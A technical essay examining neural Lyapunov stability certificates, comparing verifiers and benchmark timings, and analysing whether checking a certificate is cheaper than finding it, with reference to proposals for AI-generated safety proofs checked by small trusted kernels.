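For the system $\dot{x} = -x(x-1)^2$ with $V = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, the derivative $\dot{V} = -x^2(x-1)^2$ is negative everywhere except at 0 and 1. A random sample will practically never land exactly on 1, so $V$ passes at every sampled state, however many there are. But $x = 1$ is a second equilibrium, and every trajectory that starts above 1 converges to 1 instead of 0.

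Sampling can also miss violations that extend over a wide range of states. If 100,000 fresh random samples show no violations, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 states violate the conditions. Abate mentions work that accepts such statistical guarantees instead of a proof. With 20 variables, however, a box half as wide as the region in every direction fills about a millionth of the region's volume, so every state in that box could violate the conditions and the guarantee would still hold.

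Chang, Roohi and Gao call the average violation over the region the *Lyapunov risk* and estimate it with the loss on random samples. But a proof has to bound the worst violation, so they use a verifier to search for the state where it occurs.

Counterexamples become rare as training progresses. Yarbrough and colleagues tested verifiers on candidates for the four-variable robot arm described earlier. An early candidate had violations in 545 activation regions, and a later one in a single region. Their own tool, Hyperlyve, found that last region in 13 seconds. α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck did not find it within an hour.

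### Four kinds of verifier

All four kinds of verifier check whether the region contains a state, other than the equilibrium, where $V \le 0$ or $\dot{V} \ge 0$. They differ in what they accept as input and in what a negative result means.

An *SMT solver* takes the question as a logical formula, with $V$, the controller and the dynamics written out in full. dReal, the usual choice, also takes a tolerance $\delta$, using the theory of delta-decidability described earlier. It returns one of two answers, as Zhou, Quartz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*. "Unsatisfiable" means that no violating state exists, so the candidate is valid. "δ-satisfiable" comes with a state that violates the conditions once they have been tightened by $\delta$. That state may be a false alarm, with $\dot{V}$ slightly below zero. *Survey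 on safe robot control via learning* (2025) notes that false alarms enter the training data along with real counterexamples. dReal can handle tanh, sines and exponentials, but according to Yang and colleagues it has difficulty when a complicated controller, the dynamics and $V$ all appear in one formula.

*Mixed-integer programming* requires $V$, the controller and the dynamics to be piecewise linear. It suits models that advance in discrete time steps, where the decrease condition compares $V$ at the next state with $V$ at the current one. Suppose a ReLU has input $z$, which is known to lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, and output $y$. The encoding adds a variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1, and requires

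$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le ua, \qquad y \le z - l(1-a)$$

With $a = 1$ these constraints force $y = z$, and with $a = 0$ they force $y = 0$. The solver then finds the largest change in $V$ over the whole region and the state where it occurs. If the largest change is negative, the candidate is valid; otherwise, that state is the worst counterexample. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to systems whose dynamics are given by a neural network. When that network approximates a physical system, the proof covers only the approximation.

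*Bound propagation with branch and bound*, the method of α,β-CROWN, works on any function made of standard operations, over a box of states. To prove that a function $F$ is positive, it starts at the output and works backwards. It writes $F$ as a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs, then replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies below the ReLU if its weight is positive and above it if its weight is negative. Substituting the previous layer and repeating these steps gives a linear function of the state that never exceeds $F$ over the box and whose minimum there is easy to compute. Li and colleagues say that one such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

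α,β-CROWN first uses gradient descent to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes the bound for the whole box, then repeatedly splits any boxes that remain undecided. It returns "verified", "falsified" with a counterexample, or "unknown" if time runs out.

Hyperlyve uses *enumeration of activation regions* to check a ReLU network $V$ for smooth dynamics on a domain with flat sides. Working one layer of the network at a time, it starts in one activation region and crosses each face into the neighbouring region until it has visited them all. $V$ is linear on each region, so its minimum there lies at a corner, and checking the corners shows whether $V$ is positive. For the decrease condition, Hyperlyve applies branch and bound to the dynamics alone, as described earlier. It returns a counterexample from every region with a violation, which gives the learner far more data per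 round, or an empty list if $V$ is valid. For an early candidate on one three-variable system, it found its first counterexample in about two seconds and 220 more in the next nine seconds.

### Training candidates that a verifier can accept

Early methods required $V$ to decrease everywhere in a box, then certified the largest set $V < \rho$ that fits inside. Yang and colleagues point out that this asks for too much, because states in the box but outside that set get no guarantee anyway. In their formulation, every state in the box has to meet one of two requirements:

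- $V \ge \rho$, so the state is outside the set to be certified.
- $V$ falls by at least a fixed fraction at the next step, and the next state is still in the box.

The certified set is then the part of the box where $V < \rho$, and it can extend up to the sides. One of their examples has two variables that both shrink by 10% per step, with $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and a square box. The older formulation certifies only the disc inscribed in the square, which covers 79% of its area, while the new one certifies the whole square. The difference grows with the number of variables. In the same example with eight variables, the ball certified by the older formulation would fill only 1.6% of the box.

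With the new formulation, Yang and colleagues trained a controller and a $V$ that passed verification for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Training failed under the older formulation, where a simple gradient search kept finding counterexamples. They used this search throughout training because it takes much less computation than a verifier, and ran α,β-CROWN only at the end. The loss also included a penalty on large weights, which makes the trained networks easier to verify.

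Choosing the training states is a further difficulty. As the number of variables grows, the region of attraction fills a smaller and smaller share of any box around it, so most random samples land where no $V$ can work. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) addresses this with a theorem by Vladimir Zubov, which describes a Lyapunov function whose value reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. One form of the condition is

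$$\dot{V} = -h(x)\,(1 - V)$$

where $h$ is positive away from the equilibrium. For the earlier example $\dot{x} = -x + x^3$, the function $V = x^2$ satisfies this with $h = 2x^2$, and the set $V < 1$ is the interval from −1 to 1, the whole region of attraction. The two-stage method derives its loss from this theorem, uses gradient steps to pick training states on both sides of the edge, and enlarges the box as training proceeds.

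Li and colleagues' 2026 tutorial covers a more direct approach called *certified training*. They criticise the usual loop because it often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. Certified training divides the region into boxes and computes the verifier's bound on each. The bound is a differentiable function of the network's weights, so the learner can improve it directly by gradient descent. The learner also splits any box where the bound stays too loose. Once the bound is good enough on every box, the conditions hold throughout the region, which a low loss on sampled points cannot guarantee. On the planar drone, certified training produced a model that took a fifth as long to verify as one from the usual loop.

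### What has been certified, and how long it took

Yang and colleagues trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together for five discrete-time systems. In two of them, the controller does not receive the full state, so a second network, called an *observer*, estimates it from the sensor readings. The estimation errors become extra variables in the closed loop.

| System | Variables | Type of $V$ | Half-widths of the box | Verification |
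|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | neural | 12 for angle and speed | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | neural | 3 for both variables | 39 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | quadratic | 72° for the angle | 94 s |
| Planar drone | 6 | quadratic | 0.75 for position, 90° for tilt | 1.1 hours |
| Planar drone with lidar | 8 | quadratic | 0.1 for height, 36° for tilt | 8.9 hours |

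In each case the certified region is the part of the box where $V < \rho$. The drone, which uses lidar to measure distances to the ground, has eight variables (four physical variables and four estimation errors), while the robot arm has four. But the drone's controller has only two layers of eight units.

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with Fossil and LyZNet, which both use dReal, and with the two-stage method, which uses α,β-CROWN. The comparison used continuous-time systems with controllers fixed in advance. The table gives the seconds each tool needed to find and certify a Lyapunov function, with a limit of one hour.

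| System | Variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo, $x$ up to 10 | 2 | 12 | 225 | 410 | 8 |
| Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo, $x$ up to 100 | 2 | timeout | 175 | timeout | 19 |
| Pendulum, neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Robot arm, neural controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | failed | 3,194 |
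| Epidemic, 3 groups | 3 | 3 | 150 | not run | 7 |
| Epidemic, 10 groups | 10 | timeout | not run | not run | 77 |

On the arm, the two-stage method certified a tiny region in two runs and nothing in the others. Hyperlyve succeeded, but close to the time limit. The final check took only a small part of the 3,194 seconds.

The comparison comes from Hyperlyve's developers, and the tests were only roughly equivalent. The times are averages over successful runs, and the tools trained networks of different sizes. Fossil and Hyperlyve had to certify the conditions on a given box, whereas LyZNet and the two-stage method found their own region of attraction to certify. Still, the gap in times on the pendulum is large, and every tool either took much longer on the arm or failed.

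### The excluded neighbourhood of the equilibrium

The tools in the second table all skip a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Yarbrough and colleagues give its radius as about 0.01 for LyZNet, 0.0001 for Fossil, 0.000001 for Hyperlyve, and, after rescaling, about 0.1 for the two-stage method.

As with delta-decidability, the trouble is that $\dot{V}$ approaches zero near the equilibrium, so a tolerance, a loose bound or a rounding error can exceed it. For a smooth $V$, the gradient and the speed of the system both shrink in proportion to the distance $r$ from the equilibrium, so $\dot{V}$ shrinks like $r^2$. For a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each region, so $\dot{V}$ shrinks only like $r$. This slower decrease helps explain why Hyperlyve can get so much closer to the equilibrium.

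Inside the neighbourhood anything could happen. Consider

$$\dot{x} = x\,(10^{-14} - x^2)$$

With $V = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, the decrease condition holds at every state further than $10^{-7}$ from zero, so $V$ passes any check that skips the states within $10^{-6}$ of zero. But the equilibrium at zero is unstable, and trajectories settle at $10^{-7}$ or $-10^{-7}$. For a robot arm, a discrepancy this small would not matter. If the skipped radius is 0.1, though, the system might keep oscillating visibly inside it.

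A check that skips a neighbourhood of the equilibrium can still prove a property weaker than asymptotic stability. Li and colleagues state this property using two levels $c_1 < c_2$, with the skipped neighbourhood inside the set $V \le c_1$. If $V$ falls at a sufficient rate wherever it lies between $c_1$ and $c_2$, and trajectories cannot leave through the sides of the box, then every trajectory that starts with $V \le c_2$ reaches the set $V \le c_1$ in finite time and stays there. Yarbrough and colleagues describe their results as proofs of asymptotic stability, but their theorem assumes that $V$ decreases right up to the equilibrium, and they do not check this in their runs.

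A separate proof based on the linearised system can close the gap. Take the cart from earlier with the controller $u = -\tanh(x_1 + x_2)$, a neural network with a single unit. Near zero, $\tanh(y)$ is close to $y$, so the cart behaves almost as it did with the linear controller, for which the Lyapunov equation gave

$$W = 1.5x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2$$

With $y = x_1 + x_2$, the derivative along the new dynamics is

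$$\dot{W} = -(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + (x_1 + 2x_2)\,(y - \tanh y)$$

The last factor is at most $|y|^3/3$ in size. If $r$ is the distance from the equilibrium, then $|x_1 + 2x_2| \le \sqrt{5}\,r$ and $|y| \le \sqrt{2}\,r$, which gives

$$\dot{W} \le -r^2 + 2.11\,r^4$$

This is negative for all nonzero $r$ up to 0.68. The largest set $W \le \rho$ within that distance contains every state within 0.42 of the equilibrium, so all trajectories that come within 0.42 converge to the equilibrium. A neural certificate then only has to show that trajectories from further away reach this set.

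The same method works for any smooth closed loop whose linearisation is asymptotically stable, provided one can bound the error of the linear approximation. LyZNet already combines a quadratic Lyapunov function with a neural one. A ReLU controller with a crease at the equilibrium needs more care, because the system has a different linear approximation on each side of the crease.

The excluded neighbourhood can also introduce mistakes. Yang and colleagues examined Wu and colleagues' earlier code for a planar aircraft with six state variables. The verifier was meant to skip only states where all six variables were below 0.1 in magnitude, but it skipped every state where *any* of them was. In a box where each variable runs from −1 to 1, this left about 47% of the volume unchecked. Wu and colleagues corrected the code, but Yang and colleagues found that it could then no longer train a valid certificate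 for this system.

### When the loop finds nothing

As with the cart's quadratic $V$, a counterexample rules out only the candidate tested, and the system may still be stable. For the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system, Yarbrough and colleagues report that a candidate with one layer of eight ReLUs violated the conditions in 10 of its 16 activation regions, while a network with two layers of eight led to a valid certificate.

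The loop can fail on a stable system for several reasons:

- The network may be too small to represent any valid $V$.
- Training may get stuck.
- The verifier may run out of time on a valid candidate.
- The chosen box may extend beyond the region of attraction, in which case no $V$ can meet the conditions throughout it.

Success also depends on chance. In five runs on the same six-group epidemic model, Fossil found a valid certificate four times. A failed run therefore means only that the tool found no certificate of the chosen form within the time allowed. Proving instability requires separate evidence, such as an eigenvalue of the linearised system with a positive real part.

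### Which systems needed a trained certificate

Successful training supports Ammann's premise only if nobody could have written the certificate by hand. For three of the five models in the Hyperlyve comparison, a person can write one in a line or two.

For the Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system, no polynomial works on the whole plane, but a quadratic is enough on the benchmark's boxes. With $V = x^2 + 26y^2$,

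$$\dot{V} = 2x^2(y - 1) - 52y^2$$

Since $y - 1 \le y^2/4$ for every $y$, and $x^2 \le 100$ in the smaller box, the first term is at most $50y^2$. So $\dot{V} \le -2y^2$, and $\dot{V} = -2x^2$ where $y = 0$. The same argument works for the larger box if we replace 26 with 2,501.

The Lorenz system is famous for its chaotic behaviour, but with the benchmark's parameters it is stable. The function $V = x^2/10 + y^2 + z^2$ has

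$$\dot{V} = -2x^2 + 3xy - 2y^2 - \tfrac{16}{3}z^2$$

which is negative at every state except the equilibrium. In the epidemic model, the state consists of infection levels, which are never negative. If the infection dies out at an exponential rate when levels are low, a weighted sum of the levels with suitable positive weights is a Lyapunov function, however many groups there are.

The other two systems have neural controllers. For the pendulum, Fossil used a single layer of units that square their inputs, so $V$ is a quadratic with three coefficients. The arm is the only model in the comparison for which nobody has shown that a simple formula works. Fossil timed out searching for a quadratic, which doesn't rule one out. The arm's neural certificate is still compact, with about 490 adjustable numbers.

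Yang and colleagues' largest systems also have quadratic Lyapunov functions, with 21 coefficients for the planar drone and 36 for the drone with lidar. These formulas would fit on a page, but nobody working by hand could realistically find suitable coefficients and then prove the decrease condition through every layer of the controller and observer. Training finds the coefficients and the verifier proves the condition, and neither requires the Lyapunov function $V$ to be a neural network.

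The premise therefore holds for some small systems with neural controllers, although these results give little evidence that the certificate has to be neural. Yang and colleagues could also adjust the controller to suit the certificate, which someone certifying a controller already in use cannot do. They reached eight variables, which they describe as a moderate number, but that is well short of the 20 in the New England grid model.

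## Is checking cheaper than finding?

Ammann's third premise is that checking a certificate takes far less computing time than finding it. Hyperlyve's result on the robot arm seems to support this, since the whole search took 3,194 seconds and verifying the final Lyapunov function took 143. But α,β-CROWN could not verify the same function within an hour, which is longer than the search took. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on what counts as checking and which program does it.

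### Evidence for "yes" and evidence for "no"

For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can confirm a proposed pair in a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of Sudoku. Solving a puzzle can take many attempts, but anyone can check whether a completed grid obeys the rules.

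Complexity theorists make this precise with yes-or-no questions. A question is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has evidence that is short and quick to check, meaning that its length and the time to check it both grow at most as a power of the question's length. For example, the question of whether a sudoku of any size has a solution is in NP because a completed grid is such evidence.

If a sudoku has no solution, it is much less clear what evidence could show this. A list of every failed attempt can grow exponentially with the number of empty cells, and nobody knows a form of evidence that is always short. The question "Is this sudoku impossible?" has short evidence for its "no" answers, because a completed grid shows that a solution exists. Questions of this type make up *co-NP*.

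Some questions are in both classes. One is "Does $N$ have a prime factor below $k$?" Such a factor is evidence for "yes". The complete list of $N$'s prime factors is evidence for "no", because a computer can quickly confirm that they are all prime, that they multiply to $N$ and that none is below $k$. If every question in NP also had short evidence for "no", NP and co-NP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ, but no one has proved it.

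A single violating state shows that a candidate $V$ is invalid, just as one completed grid shows that a sudoku has a solution. Showing that $V$ is valid requires ruling out a violation at every state, which is like showing that a sudoku has no solution. Kang and Kim draw the same contrast for software. Running an exploit can confirm that it works, but no number of passed tests shows that a program has no exploit, because only a proof can cover every case.

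### Finding, verifying and checking

The claim that certificates are easy to check runs together three tasks:

- **Finding:** is there a $V$ that meets its conditions at every state of the region?
- **Verifying:** does this given $V$ meet its conditions at every state of the region?
- **Checking:** is each step correct in this recorded proof that $V$ meets its conditions?

Checking a proof is always quick relative to the proof's length, while finding one can be slow. The checker reads the proof from beginning to end and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, give the example of Metamath, a formal language for mathematics whose proof checker runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

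A verifier receives no proof, so it must settle the claim about every state itself. Finding $V$ also requires a search through many candidates, each of which raises its own verification question. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) bounds the worst-case complexity of both tasks when variables are bounded and the answer may be off by a small tolerance. Deciding whether some state violates the conditions on $V$ is then in NP, so verifying that none does is in co-NP. Finding suitable parameters for a template of $V$ is in $\Sigma_2^p$, the class for questions of the form "is there an $a$ such that for every $b$ …?" Even if the verifier answered instantly, the parameters would still have to be searched for.

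Training on samples is also hard in the worst case, even though it involves no claim about every state. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), deciding whether some choice of weights fits given data to within a given error is complete for the class *∃ℝ*, even for fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs. Problems in ∃ℝ amount to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class contains NP and is probably larger. In practice, gradient descent often finds weights that are good enough, so the result does not predict how long training takes.

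For a particular system, verifying a given $V$ can be much harder than finding a valid one, even though these worst cases suggest that finding is the harder task. In the system $\dot{x} = -x$ with $n$ variables, every trajectory moves straight toward zero. Finding a Lyapunov function is easy, since $V = \|x\|^2$ works. But suppose somebody proposes a different $V$.

To see how hard this can be, take $n$ items with a whole-number weight $w_{ij}$ for each pair, which may be negative. The puzzle is to split the items into two groups so that the weights of the pairs on opposite sides add up to more than zero. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete, and uses this to prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with a single layer of ReLUs ever gives a positive output. The same puzzle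 can be turned into a candidate Lyapunov function:

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i |x_i| \;-\; \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|$$

Since $|z| = \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$, this is a ReLU network with one hidden layer. If a split with a positive total exists, $V$ is negative at the point where $x_i = 1$ for the items in one group and $x_i = 0$ for the rest. At that point the second sum is the total of the split, which is at least 1, and the first term is at most 1/2.

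Now suppose no split has a positive total. For any state $x$, each threshold $t$ splits the items into those with $x_i > t$ and those with $x_i \le t$. The distance $|x_i - x_j|$ is the length of the range of thresholds that separate $i$ from $j$, so the second sum adds up the totals of these splits over all thresholds. That sum is never positive, so $V$ is positive everywhere except at zero.

Doubling $x$ doubles $V$, so $\dot{V} = -V$ as the state moves straight towards zero, and the decrease condition holds wherever $V$ is positive. The candidate is therefore valid exactly when the puzzle has no solution. With 50 items there are about 560 trillion possible splits, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

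### Why verifying a neural Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete

The two theorems of Yarbrough and colleagues mentioned earlier state that verifying the positivity of a ReLU network $V$ and verifying its decrease condition are both co-NP-complete. To call a question co-NP-complete is to make two claims:

- *Hardness:* every question in co-NP translates into it.
- *Membership:* its "no" answers have short evidence.

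For positivity, the proof cites a 1987 theorem by Murty and Kabadi about quadratic functions, although $V$ is piecewise linear. The result is still correct, because the puzzle above proves hardness and membership follows from the geometry of the network. If $V$ is zero or negative somewhere other than the equilibrium, it is also zero or negative at a corner of some activation region or, if that corner is the equilibrium, at a point on one of the region's edges. Such a point solves a set of linear equations, so its coordinates are fractions short enough to write down.

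For the decrease condition, Yarbrough and colleagues translate Murty and Kabadi's problem into a question about $V$. That problem asks whether a quadratic function $G$ is non-negative anywhere on a polytope, a region with flat sides. The translation has three steps:

1. Choose the weights of $V$ so that the polytope is one of its activation regions and the gradient there is $(1, \dots, 1)$.
2. Write $G$ as a sum $g_1 + \dots + g_n$.
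3. Let the dynamics be $f = (g_1, \dots, g_n)$.

In this region, $\dot{V} = \nabla V \cdot f = g_1 + \dots + g_n = G$. The states there that violate the decrease condition are exactly the points of the polytope where $G$ is non-negative, so deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

The step from one region to the whole network has a gap. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that a finite union of NP-complete problems is NP-complete, which is not true in general. If the constructed $V$ also violates the condition in some other region, the answer is "violated" regardless of $G$, so the question no longer encodes a hard problem.

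One can close the gap by choosing a domain that contains only one region. Suppose the state variables are never negative, like the infection levels in the epidemic model, and take $V = x_1 + \dots + x_n$. With the dynamics

$$\dot{x}_i = -x_i\sum_j D_{ij}\,x_j$$

for a symmetric matrix $D$, the derivative is $\dot{V} = -\sum_{i,j} D_{ij}\,x_i x_j$. Murty and Kabadi proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether the double sum is ever negative for non-negative $x$. (The decrease condition also rules out a double sum of zero, but adding a tiny positive number to each diagonal entry of $D$ deals with that case.) So verification can be hard even when $V$ is just the sum of the state variables. In the earlier example the dynamics were trivial and all the difficulty came from $V$.

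The membership half has a more serious problem. Yarbrough and colleagues justify it in one sentence, saying that a violating state is evidence one can check in polynomial time. This is true for quadratic dynamics with rational coefficients, where some violating state always has short fractions as coordinates. But the theorem covers all continuously differentiable dynamics, and in that generality a violating state may be too long to write down. Suppose that on some region away from the equilibrium

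$$\dot{V} = -\left(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 - \sum_{k=1}^{50}\left(x_{k+1} - x_k^2\right)^2$$

This is negative everywhere except at a single state, where $x_1 = 1/2$ and each later variable is the square of the previous one. The last variable is $2^{-2^{50}}$, which has about $10^{15}$ binary digits.

Evaluating $\dot{V}$ is also a problem. If the dynamics contain sines, exponentials or a tanh controller, the value of $\dot{V}$ at a state usually has infinitely many digits. A computer can calculate any number of them without establishing whether the value is exactly zero or slightly below. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) raises the same difficulty for training. When the activation function is a sigmoid, a smooth curve that involves the exponential, it is unclear whether a list of weights still counts as checkable evidence. Two of Yarbrough and colleagues' test systems,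 the pendulum and the robot arm, have this difficulty because both use tanh controllers.

Exact verification of smooth networks may well be harder than co-NP. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) cites results by Wurm on deciding whether any input leads to a given kind of output. This is ∃ℝ-complete when the activation function is a non-linear polynomial, and ∃ℝ-hard for several functions related to the exponential, including the arctangent and the Gaussian. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* shows that for a certain set of activation functions, verification is equivalent to deciding statements about real numbers that involve the exponential function. The known method for deciding all such statements relies on an unproved conjecture.

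Allowing a tolerance restores membership, because the violating state can then be rounded. For example, $\dot{V} = -(x^2 - 2)^2$ reaches zero only at $\pm\sqrt{2}$, which has infinitely many digits. With a tolerance of one millionth, the four-digit state 1.414 is evidence of a near-violation, since $\dot{V}$ there is about $-0.0000004$. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* proves that the bounded question with a tolerance is NP-complete for functions such as exponentials and sines, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves the same for a robust version of network verification that covers tanh. Yarbrough and colleagues' second theorem is therefore sound for quadratic dynamics, or with a tolerance, but not in the generality they claim, although the hardness half needs neither restriction.

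### How long a proof has to be

Unless NP = co-NP, some valid candidates have no short proof of validity in any format that a computer can check quickly. "Short" means that proof length grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the candidate's description. If every valid candidate had such a proof, verification would be in NP. Every question in co-NP translates into verification, so every question in co-NP would also be in NP, and the two classes would be equal.

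Fast checking is of little use for such a candidate. Checking time is still proportional to the length of the proof, but the proof may be too long to write down. Better AI does not change this, because the shortest proof of a given statement in a given format has a fixed length. AI can help only by proving a different statement that serves the same purpose, usually by choosing another $V$.

The length of a proof can depend heavily on its format. With 20 variables, the box-splitting proof described earlier would need about $10^{18}$ boxes, and a checker that processed a billion per second would take more than 30 years. But if the derivative is $-(x_1^2 + \dots + x_{20}^2)$, a proof that can use algebra fits on one line.

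When a short proof exists, checking it can take far less computation than finding it, as sum-of-squares certificates show. For a polynomial of degree 4 in 50 variables, a standard solver factorises a matrix with about $10^{11}$ entries in every iteration, which takes roughly $10^{16}$ operations. The checker only has to multiply out $z^\top Q z$ for the finished matrix $Q$, compare coefficients and confirm that $Q$ is positive semidefinite. Leaving rounding errors aside, this takes about $10^9$ operations, ten million times fewer than one iteration of the search.

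Tegmark and Omohundro give a general reason to expect that proofs of safety exist. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they argue, somebody can violate any safety property that has no proof. But this argument does not limit how long the proof may be. A computer with only 1,000 bits of memory has about $10^{301}$ states, and a proof that went through them one by one would be useless.

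### Search time and verification time in practice

The theorems concern worst cases, so measurements are needed to tell whether verifying is faster than finding on actual control problems. Yarbrough and colleagues' experiments allow several comparisons. Times are in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

| System | Two-stage method: pre-computation | Two-stage method: certification | Hyperlyve: whole search | Hyperlyve: verifying the final $V$ | α,β-CROWN: verifying the same $V$ |
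|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo, $x$ up to 10 | 258 | 152 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo, $x$ up to 100 | timeout | – | 19 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| Pendulum, neural controller | 395 | 200 | 11 | 6.5 | 14.7 |
| Lorenz system | 269 | 156 | 43 | 11.7 | 32.7 |
| Robot arm, neural controller | 366 | failed | 3,194 | 143 | timeout |
| Epidemic, 5 groups | not run | not run | 10.3 | 3.2 | 140 |
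| Epidemic, 10 groups | not run | not run | 77 | about 3 | timeout |

In the two-stage method, pre-computation trains a first candidate and estimates the region of attraction. Yarbrough and colleagues count the second stage, certification, as verification. Where both stages succeeded, pre-computation took between 1.7 and 2 times as long as certification (395 seconds against 200 for the pendulum). That difference is hardly large enough to call verification "far cheaper".

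Hyperlyve's search time covers training and every round of verification, including the last, so it would exceed the time for one verification even if training took no time. The search takes 1.7 times as long as one verification for the pendulum and more than 20 times as long for the robot arm and the largest epidemic model. Part of that gap probably comes from repeated verification. For the arm, checking all the regions of a rejected candidate took 125 to 136 seconds, almost as long as verifying the valid one, so ten such rounds would account for about 40% of the search time.

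The choice of verifier matters even more. On five of the seven systems in the table, α,β-CROWN took longer to verify the finished $V$ than Hyperlyve had taken to find and verify it. On the 10-group epidemic model, Hyperlyve's whole search took 77 seconds, while α,β-CROWN ran for an hour without an answer. Hyperlyve trains networks that suit its own method, and a verifier that works differently can lose all of the advantage. (The shortest times deserve less weight, because they probably consist largely of start-up time.)

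Rejecting a bad candidate tends to be quick while it still has many violations, but accepting a good one requires checking the entire region. All three tools that Yarbrough and colleagues compared found a first counterexample to the arm's early candidate, which had hundreds of violations, in under three seconds. Even Hyperlyve needed far longer to accept the final candidate.

These figures leave out much of the work of finding, including training the controllers and choosing network sizes and settings. Yarbrough and colleagues also did not count failed runs, which would have added to the total for finding, particularly for the two-stage method on the arm.

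Even Yang and colleagues, who leave verification until after training, need several runs of the verifier to find the largest set $V < \rho$ that they can certify. They use bisection, so each run halves the range of possible values for $\rho$, and ten runs narrow it by a factor of about 1,000.

The times in the table compare finding with verifying. None of them is for checking a recorded proof, so they do not directly test the premise in the sense that matters most for Ammann's proposal.

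### The dispute over verification and generation

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that checking a proof generally takes less computation than finding one. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed, but a computer can quickly recognise a valid one. They conclude that formal verification is fundamentally a search problem, and propose that AI write the code and its proof while people keep control of the proof checker. Their argument is about checking proofs that have already been written out, and it is right for those of manageable length.

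AI alignment researchers debate the broader claim that verification is easier than generation for tasks in general. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano the view that verifying solutions is generally easy. It says that if this view is right, people could delegate most kinds of work to AI, because they could recognise bad results.

Checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. The system $\dot{x} = -x$ gave a less extreme example, where finding a Lyapunov function was trivial but verifying someone else's could be very hard. In both cases, checking is hard because it must work for any submission, including one designed to be confusing.

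A natural reply is to require whoever submits the object to prove that it works. This is easy for the one-word program. If someone submits a program whose behaviour is obscure and cannot supply a proof short enough to check, we can reject it. Verifying an object then only requires checking its proof, but this rule also rejects some objects that work, including programs that do halt.

According to Wei, how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one depends on the task. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei adds that people can make checking easier through preparation, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or tests for a program. For stability, the useful preparation is a proof, since no set of tests covers every state.

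In control theory, checking has little advantage over finding when the system is linear. Solving the Lyapunov equation for $n$ variables takes a number of operations proportional to $n^3$, and so does confirming by ordinary matrix multiplication that a given $P$ satisfies it. The lack of advantage hardly matters, because both tasks take little computation.

### When the premise holds

For Ammann's purpose, the premise does not have to hold for every valid $V$. The search AI can choose among many Lyapunov functions, and sometimes among controllers, so it can look for one with a short proof. The checker can enforce this by limiting the length of proofs it accepts. This limit cannot make the checker accept a false certificate, and if the AI keeps failing to find a short enough proof for one $V$, it has to propose another.

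Still, a short proof has to exist for at least one available $V$, and nobody can guarantee that for an arbitrary closed loop. For polynomial systems, no computable function bounds the size of the certificate. The prospects are best when one team designs the controller and the certificate together, because someone certifying an existing controller can vary only $V$ and the form of the proof.

Under these conditions the AI does the work of establishing that $V$ is valid, and everyone else only has to read the result. This is especially useful when several parties need assurance, such as a manufacturer, a grid operator and a regulator, because one computationally intensive search can then serve them all.

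It also requires the search to produce a proof that others can check. When Hyperlyve accepts a Lyapunov function, it outputs an empty list of counterexamples. A regulator who doubts the result has to run Hyperlyve again, or run another verifier that may time out, and then trust whichever program they ran.

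## How small the trusted checker can be

Ammann's fourth premise is that the checking program stays small enough to trust. Today's verifiers for neural controllers are large numerical programs, and researchers have found several that accepted false claims. However, a verifier can record its steps as a proof that a much smaller program can check.

### Small programs that check large proofs

Proof assistants such as Lean already work this way. In Lean, every statement is a type, roughly as "whole number" is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, explain that people rarely write these expressions by hand. Instead, they use *tactics*, programs that fill in proof steps. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that the finished expression has the right type. A faulty tactic may fail to find a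 proof, but it cannot cause Lean to accept a false theorem if the kernel is correct.

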